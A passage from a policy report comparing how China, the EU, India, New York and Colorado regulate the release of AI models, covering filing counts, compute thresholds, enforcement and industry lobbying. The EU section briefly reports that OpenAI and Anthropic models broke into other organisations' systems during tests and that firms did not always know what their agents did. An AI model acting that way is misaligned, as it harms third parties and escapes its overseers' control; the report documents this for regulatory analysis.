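After an important update, a company must reassess the model in-house. It must also report changes to its filed information within ten working days, according to Pi and colleagues. Chinese companies update their models often, but the regulator's notice for September and October 2026 lists only one changed filing, so most updates seem to go ahead without a published change to the filing. CSET doubts that officials can enforce the stricter parts of the standard in a competitive and fast-moving industry.

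### How the official counts have grown

By 31 October 2026, companies had filed 1,245 generative AI services and registered 955 applications or functions, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The earlier figures below come from Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025) and two MLex summaries of official statements, *China's generative AI services see surge in filings, registration in 2024* (2025) and *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

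| Date | Services filed | Added in the period | Products registered | Added in the period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 64 | 64 | None reported | None reported |
| End of 2024 | 302 | 238 | 105 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 446 | 435 | 330 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 497 | 955 | 520 |

New filings rose from about 20 a month in 2024 to 37 a month in 2025 and 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026. Registrations grew faster and overtook new filings in 2026, partly because of 224 registrations in September and October.

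ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) points out that these totals are not counts of models or companies. The totals also differ from those in the CAC's algorithm register, which had 5,822 entries in November 2025. The latest notice gives no figures for refusals, withdrawals or waiting times, so readers cannot use it to calculate an approval rate or a typical wait.

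### New rules for phones, companions and agents

The review now also covers new kinds of product. The filings for September and October 2026 included three services that run on phones and one that imitates human interaction. For models that run on a device, the standard requires activation through an official channel, an on-device keyword filter and safety logs. The government issued separate measures for human-like services in 2026. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), an overview for companies, includes these measures.

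The filing requirement may next extend to AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions. *Boiling the Frog* (2026) describes an official document that directs regulators to use filing, testing and product recalls for agents in sensitive sectors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), published in October, nevertheless concludes that the Chinese rules do not yet cover agents. The difference may be timing, because an instruction to regulators does not by itself impose a duty on developers. By October 2026, a comprehensive AI law had been on the government's legislative plan since 2023 but had not passed.

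### Building on a model that has already passed

A company can avoid the full review by building its product on somebody else's filed model, which requires registration instead. Sabio (2026) recommends this to foreign companies in *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration*. He writes for AppInChina, a firm that helps companies enter the Chinese market, so the advice is also marketing. In *What is China's AIGC Filing?* (2026), he explains that a company needs the full filing if it develops, fine-tunes or hosts a model itself. Registration is quicker to prepare for, but the company gives up control of the model.

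Registration resembles the 510(k) route for medical devices, but a registered product must run the filed model itself, while a new device only has to be similar to its predecessor. This makes a chain like the one that led from hernia mesh to pelvic mesh less likely. However, the product's own instructions, data and tools can still change what users see, and the local office checks the product without a full security assessment.

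The regulator created the registration route, so most companies that use it are complying with the rules. A company is avoiding the review if it drops its own model to escape it. The rise in registrations could reflect such avoidance, but it could also reflect developers choosing filed models because they are good and cheap.

### Private use, foreign launches and open weights

A company can also stay exempt by using its system only internally. Selling only to businesses is riskier, because the Measures cover APIs, and a customer that puts the model into a public product brings that product under the rules. Exempt systems do not appear in the filing lists, so the lists cannot be used to count the companies that have chosen this option.

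The Measures leave two other openings. They do not cover services available only outside mainland China, although export controls that China proposed in October 2026 could restrict some overseas deployments. They also regulate services, not files, so a developer that only publishes a model's parameters arguably does not need to file. According to Sabio, anyone who then hosts that model for the mainland public must file. Open-weight release would therefore move the duty to file for public services in China from the developer to the host, but people could still download the model and run it privately.

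Developers also have ordinary commercial reasons to launch abroad or publish their models, so these openings alone do not show that companies use them to avoid the review.

### Apple's negotiated launch

Apple's wait for approval is the best documented. The company released Apple Intelligence in the United States in autumn 2024 and at one point expected to launch it in mainland China in May 2025. It then postponed the launch to the end of 2025 and again to spring 2026, while the approval process kept it "in the dark", according to *Apple prepares to debut first AI features in China in December* (Gurman, 2026). Gurman, a Bloomberg reporter, relied on anonymous sources.

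Approval came in July 2026, but Apple then held further talks with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. On 29 September, Apple received permits for recent iPhones to support the features. Hürriyet Daily News' *Apple AI tools come to China after two-year delay* (2026) reported that a developer trial began on 4 November and that Apple planned to open the features to the public in December.

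As concessions, Apple agreed to work with Alibaba's Qwen models, left out its own image-generation tools and limited some text features. It also developed safeguards with Alibaba, including a filter that lets the government approve continuing updates to the models. The review thus affected the product's contents and future updates as well as its launch date.

It is harder to say whether this was displacement. Guangzhou's published procedure includes feedback from provincial officials, so a company that changes its model in response is still using the review. But Pi and colleagues found no explicit legal basis for the repeated offline consultations between developers and local CAC offices. Apple's talks with the industry ministry were further from the published procedure, since none of Guangzhou's six steps includes that ministry. Apple is a large foreign company with unusually complex products,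 so its two-year delay may not be typical.

### Enforcement and disputes

Officials can warn a company, criticise it publicly, order corrections or suspend its service, and other laws allow heavier penalties. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the CAC can have other agencies block it. Products already on the market must display the name and number of the filed or registered model they use, which makes an unfiled product easier to spot.

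App stores do part of the enforcement. Some have removed noncompliant apps and now require an algorithm registration number for new listings, according to Pi and colleagues.

The Measures let users complain about a service but do not give companies a way to appeal a refusal. The only options in the Guangzhou guide are to correct and resubmit the filing or to make a new one. Chinese law generally allows lawsuits against government agencies, but a company that has received only feedback may have no final decision to challenge. Like a drug company dealing with the FDA, it also has reason to stay on good terms with its reviewers. These conditions favour private consultation over litigation, although they do not show how many companies disagree with the decisions they receive.

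### A routine procedure or control of content

Many companies pass the review, and some local governments encourage them to apply. Shenzhen offers up to one million yuan for each registered algorithm. The Beijing government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) presents the city's more than 200 filed models, 30% of the national total, as an industrial achievement. Officials in such cities have reason to help local companies pass, and applicants can tell roughly what to prepare for from the numerical pass marks.

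But the procedure gives officials wide discretion over content. The rules do not define which services can influence public opinion, and the list of 31 risks includes any "other content prohibited by laws and administrative regulations". CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) links the standards to leaders' concern that AI tools could produce content the Communist Party objects to. It also finds that the standards body has become less transparent.

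The rising counts suggest that the review is usually manageable for a domestic company that accepts the content rules. They do not show that officials use their discretion lightly, because companies may remove features or abandon products before applying. Apple's missing image tools are a rare case where outsiders can see what was left out.

The standard's 31 risks do not specifically include a model's ability to break into computers or help someone make a weapon. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) argues that the existing assessments could be extended to more severe dangers. The CAC already has the offices and procedures for this but would need different tests. A company can often correct forbidden answers with filters and further training, while a dangerous ability may be inseparable from skills that make the model useful. China's high number of approvals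 is therefore weak evidence that licensing models based on their dangerous abilities would go as smoothly.

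## The European Union's duties before a model is placed on the market

A developer can release a general-purpose AI model in the European Union without prior approval. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, instead requires developers of the most powerful models to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, and to assess and reduce the dangers themselves. The Commission can intervene after release, so in Biber and Ruhl's terms, release is permitted until prohibited.

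The model duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The evidence consists of legal texts, official statements and press reports, and the period is too short for statistics.

### Thresholds and notification

The European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* gives two thresholds for training computation. Above 10²³ arithmetic operations, a model that can generate language counts as general-purpose. Above 10²⁵, the law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", a danger of large-scale harm such as a biological attack, a major cyberattack or loss of human control. The Commission first proposed 10²² for the lower threshold and raised it tenfold after a consultation, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). By May 2026, the Commission was also reviewing the higher threshold.

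Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains. Providers of systemic-risk models must also assess and reduce those risks, protect the model against theft and attack, and report serious incidents. Providers that publish a model under an open licence are exempt from some duties unless the model poses systemic risk, according to the CADE Project's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*.

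The procedure for classifying a model is in the European Commission's *Article 52*, an online edition of the amended law:

1. The developer notifies the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10²⁵ operations, or of learning that it will reach them.
2. It may argue in the notification that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk.
3. If the Commission finds the argument insufficient, it rejects it and the stricter duties apply.
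4. The Commission may also designate other models on its own initiative, using criteria besides computation. After six months, the developer can ask it to reconsider, but must give new reasons.

None of these steps delays a release. The two-week limit applies to the developer, and the article sets no deadline for the Commission's answer. A developer that fails to rebut the presumption has more duties but is not banned from releasing the model.

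### The safety report

The details of risk assessment are in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted for the Commission over nine months. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote its chapter on safety and security. A company that signs the code must send a Safety and Security Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises these models, before placing a model on the market. The report sets out the systemic risks the company identified, its analysis of them and what it did to reduce them, according to BCLP's *The EU's general purpose AI code of practice*.

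CSET notes that signatories must also go through the risk process before a significant update. They therefore gain little by presenting a new model as an update. CSET thinks the chapter goes far beyond current industry practice and could improve safety if enough companies adopt it.

The report contains some of what a drug company would put in an FDA application, but the model can go on sale without the AI Office accepting it. The report may be most useful later, if the model causes harm that its developer had dismissed as unlikely, because officials will have a record of what the developer believed at release and why.

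### A model near the threshold

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A common estimate is six operations per parameter per token, which gives 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³, or 9 × 10²⁴ operations. The model is general-purpose, but 10% below the systemic-risk threshold. The developer now has a choice about further training:

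| Plan | Added operations | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full further training | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.05 × 10²⁵ | Presumed systemic risk, so the developer must notify |
| Shortened training | 0.9 × 10²⁴ | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | No presumption and no notification |

If the developer commits to the full plan on 1 March, it must notify the Commission by 15 March, even if training will last until May. If it chooses the shorter plan, it can make up for the shorter training with better data, or by letting the model reason for longer when it answers questions. The two models might be about equally dangerous. The Commission could still designate the model from the shorter plan, but it would first have to learn what that model can do.

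Releasing only a smaller variant of a covered model would not help a developer avoid these duties, according to DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Developers supply the computation figures. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarizes an open letter in which three civil society groups and several researchers and lawmakers asked the EU to build the capacity to check those figures.

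A company that modifies someone else's model can take on a provider's duties. The Commission's guidelines, which are not legally binding, set the threshold at one third of the computation used to train the original model. For a model trained with 1.05 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 3.5 × 10²⁴. A customer that fine-tunes this model with 10²² operations is far below it, while one that uses 4 × 10²⁴ becomes a provider and may take on the systemic-risk duties.

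Because the threshold is one third of the original model's training compute, it rises with that compute. If the original took 9 × 10²⁵ operations, another company could add 2.9 × 10²⁵ and stay below the threshold. That is almost three times the amount that triggers the presumption for a model trained from scratch. The original developer keeps its duties for the model it released, but it may know nothing about the changes.

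### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission can now demand information, test models, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can also ask a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The AI Office may begin with a "structured dialogue", so the law allows for negotiation.

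The Commission's procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), let its testers ask for as much access as the provider's own employees have, including to the model's parameters. In urgent cases, the Commission can also keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, which is the closest the EU system comes to pre-release approval. The Commission needs a risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the provider has broken the law, whereas Chinese officials can keep a model off the market by not responding.

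So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, describes its supervision before August as "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In late August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. In one, the AI Office asked developers of advanced models about security, external testing and monitoring after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Companies therefore had a reason to join those talks, which could spare them a formal request.

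OpenAI and Anthropic received closer attention because their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported that both companies told the Commission about the incidents privately before announcing them in July. They also handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The matter began in an informal channel and moved into the published procedure, which is the reverse of displacement.

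On 6 November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred and which affected Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that officials had learned of some cases from the press and that companies did not always know what their agents were doing (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). The Commission has also acknowledged that OpenAI did not file a required report on an incident in May (Soares, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026).

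The AI Office has about 125 staff for all its work. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, thinks that is far too few.

### Models still in testing

The incidents exposed a disagreement about when the duties begin. The Commission says the duties apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. But much of the law depends on whether a model has been "placed on the market", and the law exempts research. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels whom Soares interviewed, sees no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to unreleased models.

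Four members of the European Parliament, including Benifei, argue that the current rules do not apply to research, testing or development. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that officials can enforce the law from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reported both positions.

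The European Commission's *General FAQ* defines placing on the market to include access through an API or a download, as well as internal use that is essential to a service for others or that affects the rights of people in the EU. A developer that uses a new model only for its own research may still fall outside the definition. If the strictest duties begin only when a model is placed on the market, a company could keep its most dangerous model in the laboratory for months, with access to the internet, before those duties applied.

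### Products that companies withheld from Europe

A company can avoid the AI Act's model duties by not offering its model in the EU. Several companies have delayed or withheld AI products there, but the best-known cases involved other laws:

| Product | What the company did | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | Postponed its EU launch in June 2023, then launched in July | Ireland's data protection regulator wanted more information on privacy |
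| Meta's AI assistant | Postponed its European launch in June 2024, then launched a limited version in March 2025 | The same regulator asked Meta to delay training on users' public posts |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Announced in June 2024 that it would hold the features back, then released them in spring 2025 | Apple named the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law |
| Meta's Llama models that process images | Announced in July 2024 that it would withhold them, then excluded EU residents and companies from the licence | Meta cited unpredictable regulation, and press reports pointed to data protection law |

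The four decisions show that large companies will hold a product back from the EU over a legal dispute, and that the delay is often temporary. Announcing the delay publicly can also put pressure on the regulator, since European customers may blame the regulator for the missing product. All four decisions came before the model duties applied, so they cannot show how developers respond to those duties.

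European officials also had to wait months to get Anthropic's Mythos model for testing. The delay was caused by US export control orders rather than any European rule. An EU official told AFP that this could happen again.

### Bargaining over the Code and the timetable

Companies contested the model rules mainly while officials were still writing them. Developers took part in the consultations on the Code of Practice and could still decline to sign it when it was published in July 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed. Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Meta argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act.

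Meta is still bound by the law even though it refused to sign the Code. It has to show that it complies in some way other than the Code, which the Commission has already accepted as a method. But it avoids promising to send the AI Office a report in the Code's format before each launch. If Meta and the Commission disagree about what the law requires, they will have to argue from the law itself.

In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the model duties and the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those employers use to screen job applicants. The model duties took effect on schedule a month later.

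The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025 and that became law the following July, delayed the start of the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. According to Pala (2026), in *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*, lawmakers hurried it through because industry and member states feared that neither companies nor regulators were ready. Technical standards were also late, so lobbying does not fully explain the delay. Raposo (2026), who considers the high-risk rules excessive, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes were largely cosmetic and only delayed the rules.

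The Omnibus kept August 2026 as the start date for enforcing the rules on models and gave the AI Office more of the enforcement work. Companies that had asked for a pause got most of what they wanted on high-risk systems but nothing on frontier models.

The next dispute may involve governments as well as companies, because President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American firms. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January. Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. A fined company can ask the EU's Court of Justice to cancel or reduce the fine. In early December the Commission said it had sent the two companies only requests for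 information, so neither yet had a fine or a market restriction to challenge.

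## India's permission advisory and New York's release ban

European companies asked for a pause in the AI Act's duties on models and did not get one, but opponents of new rules did better in India and New York. Each government dropped a rule that would have barred some releases, and neither had enforced it. India told platforms on 1 March 2024 to get permission before offering under-tested AI models, and withdrew the requirement two weeks later. New York's legislature voted in June 2025 to forbid the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, and the governor then negotiated the ban's removal. The legal texts show what changed in each case, but the reasons come mostly from press reports and law firms, which are better evidence of the order of events than of their causes.

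### India's two advisories

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued the advisory on a Friday evening, shortly before a national election. The Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (2024) traces it to an answer Google's Gemini chatbot gave a journalist about Prime Minister Narendra Modi. The advisory covered "under-testing / unreliable" AI models and software. Platforms could offer them to Indian users only "with explicit permission of the Government of India", according to the text quoted in LatestLY's *Seek Nod Before Launching AI Models in India*.

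The advisory's wording described a licence, but it did not specify how much testing was enough or what made a model unreliable, and it set no deadline for the ministry to answer. All language models give some wrong answers, so officials could have called any of them unreliable.

The legal basis was also doubtful. The IAPP's *India’s foray into regulating AI* points out that advisories are not binding under Indian law. The ministry relied on 2021 rules that require intermediaries, such as social networks, to take care over the content they carry. An intermediary that neglects those duties can lose its legal protection against claims over what its users post, so the advisory was a threat even though it was not binding. But a company that offers its own chatbot may not be an intermediary, because its own product generates the answers.

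Sinha (2024), in *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory*, called the advisory a "rushed foray" into regulation. Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, called it a "bad move by India", according to the Indian legal site IPRMENTLAW (2024). Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a minister in the department, then said that only large platforms needed permission and startups did not, and the law firm Fox Mandal relayed this to its readers. The advisory still addressed intermediaries and platforms in general, so a startup had to trust the minister's statement over the text.

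The ministry replaced the advisory on 15 March, one day before platforms had to report on their compliance. The main changes appear in Saraf and Partners' *Advisory on AI usage by platforms and intermediaries* and Lexplosion's *MeitY publishes revised advisory on deployment of AI models by intermediaries*:

| Subject | Advisory of 1 March 2024 | Advisory of 15 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Under-tested or unreliable models | Government permission and a label | A label only |
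| Warning users about errors | Suggests a consent pop-up | Allows a pop-up or an equivalent |
| Unlawful content | Refers to the 2021 rules | Adds content that other laws forbid |
| Report to the ministry | Due by 16 March | None |

The new text therefore broadened the duty to screen for unlawful content and dropped the permission requirement. The ministry sent it to eight large social media companies, according to Business Today's *New advisory of MeitY* (2024).

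*India's Nimble AI Approach* (Nachiappan, 2024) treats the withdrawal as a sign that the government can adapt quickly. It could also mean that the ministry had announced a licence without working out how to run one. The public criticism came before the withdrawal and probably contributed to it, but the two texts do not show what companies told officials in private. Companies had no application procedure to use and no refusal to appeal, so the argument took place in public statements over two weeks, much faster than a court could have handled it.

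### How New York's ban would have worked

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores sponsored New York's bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. The version that legislators passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), barred large developers from deploying any frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that acted without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

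The bill did not create a pre-release review, because no official had to examine the model. A release would have gone as follows:

1. The developer writes a safety and security protocol, which describes its tests and its protections against misuse and theft.
2. It publishes a redacted copy and sends that copy to the state's attorney general and its homeland security division, which can ask to see more.
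3. It tests the model and records the results in enough detail for others to repeat the tests.
4. It puts safeguards in place, decides for itself whether the remaining risk is reasonable, and releases the model or holds it back.
5. If the attorney general disagrees, he or she can sue for a fine or a court order.

MultiState's *New York’s AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* describes the ban as covering models that the developer determines to be too risky. The bill has no such limit. A developer that thought its model was safe could still have lost in court if a judge found the risk unreasonable.

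Disputes over release would thus have gone to court by design, with the attorney general as plaintiff. The developer would not have had to wait for an official's approval, but it would also have lacked the assurance of having one. "Unreasonable" has no numerical meaning, and a judge might have had to apply it after a disaster, when the danger looked more obvious than before release. Supporters could answer that negligence law has long required companies to judge what is reasonable. A fixed list of tests would also go out of date quickly.

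### The negotiation with the governor

A New York governor can sign a bill on the understanding that legislators will pass agreed changes, known as chapter amendments, the following year. Governor Kathy Hochul used this method. She first proposed replacing the whole bill with text nearly identical to California's SB 53, and the talks initially seemed to stall, according to the political magazine City & State New York (2025). Legislative leaders then won some stronger provisions.

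Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported on 11 December that the draft no longer contained the ban on risky releases or the duty to report security incidents, citing a person familiar with the talks. The final law does contain the reporting duty. Hochul reportedly wanted a flat maximum fine of $1 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The final law allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the original amounts.

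Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December 2025 and its replacement on 27 March 2026. The original was to take effect ninety days after it became law, which was 19 March. The ban may therefore have been in force on paper for eight days, although everyone involved knew its replacement was coming.

### The two New York texts compared

The replacement, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the earlier text and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

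| Subject | Bill passed in June 2025 | Law from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a dangerous model | Unlawful if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No general ban |
| Safeguards | Must prevent unreasonable risk | Must follow the developer's own published framework |
| Publication | Safety protocol before deployment | Standing framework, plus a report on each new model by the time of release |
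| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs, or distilled from such a model for over $5 million | Over 10²⁶ operations, counting later training |
| Developers with the fullest duties | Over $100 million spent on computing for frontier models | Over $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates |
| Level of harm | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
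| Meaning of "deploy" | Includes the developer's own use, except for development, testing or legal compliance | Covers only access for third parties |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Attorney general's remedies | Fines up to $10 million, then $30 million, and court orders | Fines up to $1 million, then $3 million |

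The RAISE Act as first introduced included annual audits and whistleblower protections, but legislators removed both before passing it, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) wrongly lists them among the things the later rewrite removed.

One of several smaller changes that also favour developers concerns distillation, in which a developer uses a large model or its answers to train a smaller one with similar abilities. Suppose a company spends $20 million and 2 × 10²⁵ operations to distil a covered model. The passed bill would have treated the result as a frontier model. The 2027 law does not, even if the result is almost as capable as the original, because 2 × 10²⁵ operations is only a fifth of the law's threshold.

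The new text also narrows the definition of a reportable incident. Under the passed bill, the theft of a model's parameters counted if it gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Under the new text, it counts only if it leads to death or injury or if the incident fits another category.

In other respects the new law goes further. It also covers the danger that a model might evade its developer's control. Large developers must send officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Officials therefore learn something about unreleased models, which the EU's rules may not cover. A new office in the Department of Financial Services oversees the law, charges developers for its costs and can write further rules. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, the sponsor's account, presents that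 office as an advance on California's law.

Two provisions could still make a release unlawful. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. The statement lists the company's name, addresses, main owners and contacts, so this requirement registers developers without assessing their models.

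The other provision requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. If a company promises in its framework to withhold models above some level of danger, releasing one would break the law. But the company sets that level itself, and may change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law therefore gives a cautious company a reason to promise less. The company must also state in its framework when it considers a model "substantially modified" enough to need a new report, which leaves some room to present a major change as a minor update.

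### California's veto and its second law

A year earlier, in 2024, California's legislature had passed SB 1047, which included a comparable ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The technology industry ran major lobbying campaigns over the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, according to MultiState. In 2025 California enacted SB 53, which requires frameworks, reports on new models and incident reports, but does not ban risky releases. City & State New York says that legislators changed SB 53 significantly at the request of AI developers.

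SB 53 caps every fine at $1 million and gives developers 15 days to report most critical incidents, compared with 72 hours in New York. Unlike New York's law, it protects whistleblowers at frontier developers. Neither state requires independent audits, although the working group that advised California on AI policy had recommended them.

Hochul copied much of her text from California, so the two states are not independent evidence that release bans fail. Matching California also gave her a reason for the rewrite besides lobbying, because developers could meet both states' rules with largely the same documents. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry against sponsors who wanted stronger rules. This is plausible because the industry had fought SB 1047, and the rewrite removed New York's closest equivalent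 to that bill. But comparing the texts cannot show which company asked for which change, or how much Hochul would have cut without industry pressure.

### The federal campaign against state laws

Companies that fail to stop a state bill in the legislature can sue once the governor signs it. The Administrative Procedure Act covers only federal agencies, so they usually rely on the Constitution and name the state's attorney general as defendant. In December 2025 the federal government prepared to join these cases. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on 11 December. The order told the U.S. attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws. It also cut off some federal broadband money to states with AI laws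 that the administration considered "onerous".

Axios reported Hochul's rewrite on the day Trump signed the order, so she cannot have proposed it in response to the signed order. According to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the Justice Department moved the task force's work in October 2026 into a broader Super Intelligence Task Force, which also deals with crime and national security.

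The administration has used guidance as well as lawsuits. In July 2026 the FTC asked for comments on a proposed policy statement saying that federal law overrides state laws like Colorado's where they conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that the FTC has no authority to override state law. Congress has been considering bills that would override it.

### xAI's suit against Colorado

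Colorado's 2024 law, SB 24-205, required developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help employers choose staff or banks approve mortgages, to take reasonable care against discrimination. It did not regulate the release of frontier models. xAI sued on 9 April 2026, less than three months before the law was due to take effect. It brought six constitutional claims, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. One was that the law violated the First Amendment by restricting how developers design AI systems and forcing them to speak on contested public issues.

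The US Justice Department joined the case on 24 April. CNA's *US Justice Department intervenes in xAI challenge to Colorado tech law* reported that the department argued the law denied people equal protection, because it required companies to guard against unintended discrimination but allowed some discrimination in favour of diversity. In the department's *Justice Department Intervenes in xAI Lawsuit*, a senior official said such laws "threaten national and economic security".

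Three days later the parties had agreed to suspend the case and stop Colorado's attorney general from enforcing the law. The US District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) approved the agreement and also covers any replacement law from the same legislative session. xAI has 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules to request a preliminary injunction. The attorney general may not pursue violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on that request. Read literally, the order permanently protects companies for what they do in that period.

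On 14 May Colorado replaced the law with SB 26-189. SB 26-189 drops the duty of reasonable care, annual impact assessments and the duty to report discrimination to the attorney general, according to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026). The new law keeps or adds duties to notify people, explain adverse decisions and offer human review where commercially reasonable.

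The lawsuit was only partly responsible for the law's final rewrite. Governor Jared Polis had invited revisions when he signed the law in 2024, and legislators had already postponed it in August 2025. An analysis on LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, attributes the rewrite mainly to business pressure and the governor's working group, and says the suit and the federal position influenced its speed. That fits the dates, since the effort to amend the law was about two years old when xAI sued.

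Colorado adopted its rules on 19 November 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). If xAI's 28 days run from that date, they end on 17 December. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) notes that xAI may choose not to file, and the order has no provision for that. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the April order still blocks enforcement. By early December no judge had ruled on whether either version was constitutional.

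### A state that did not agree to wait

In 2026 Minnesota banned AI tools that create realistic nude images of people from ordinary photographs, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. This is closer to a release ban than Colorado's law, since a company must remove the function or keep it out of the state. With no truce in place, xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the ban took effect, and the Justice Department again filed in support (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*).

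The judge refused an emergency order on 31 July and a preliminary injunction on 4 September. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the main reason was that xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law. The judge also found no irreparable harm and did not assess whether xAI was likely to win its free speech claim. xAI appealed the same day. The ban stayed in force, so federal support had not been enough to stop a law the state was willing to defend.

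### Disputes that end before a review exists

None of these disputes fits the displacement claim well, because no working review had produced a decision for anyone to contest. India's ministry came closest to running such a review, but it withdrew the permission requirement before the first reports were due. The New York and Colorado disputes ended or paused in negotiations over the text of the laws.

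Early bargaining makes later evidence harder to interpret. If New York's law produces few lawsuits after January 2027, that will be weak evidence of how developers would react to a ban on risky releases, because the ban was removed from the law. The reviews that take effect are likely to be the ones that developers found tolerable or could not stop, so a study that starts on the date a law takes effect will miss the others.

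Dropping a rule early does not always reduce safety. India's permission requirement was so vague that officials could have used it against a chatbot for an answer about a politician, and removing it prevented that. New York's ban was much more carefully defined and aimed at mass casualties, so removing it was a greater loss for safety. In both cases, the public never found out whether officials would have used the rule sparingly or whether developers would have changed their models to comply.

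## The 2026 export-control order against Anthropic's models

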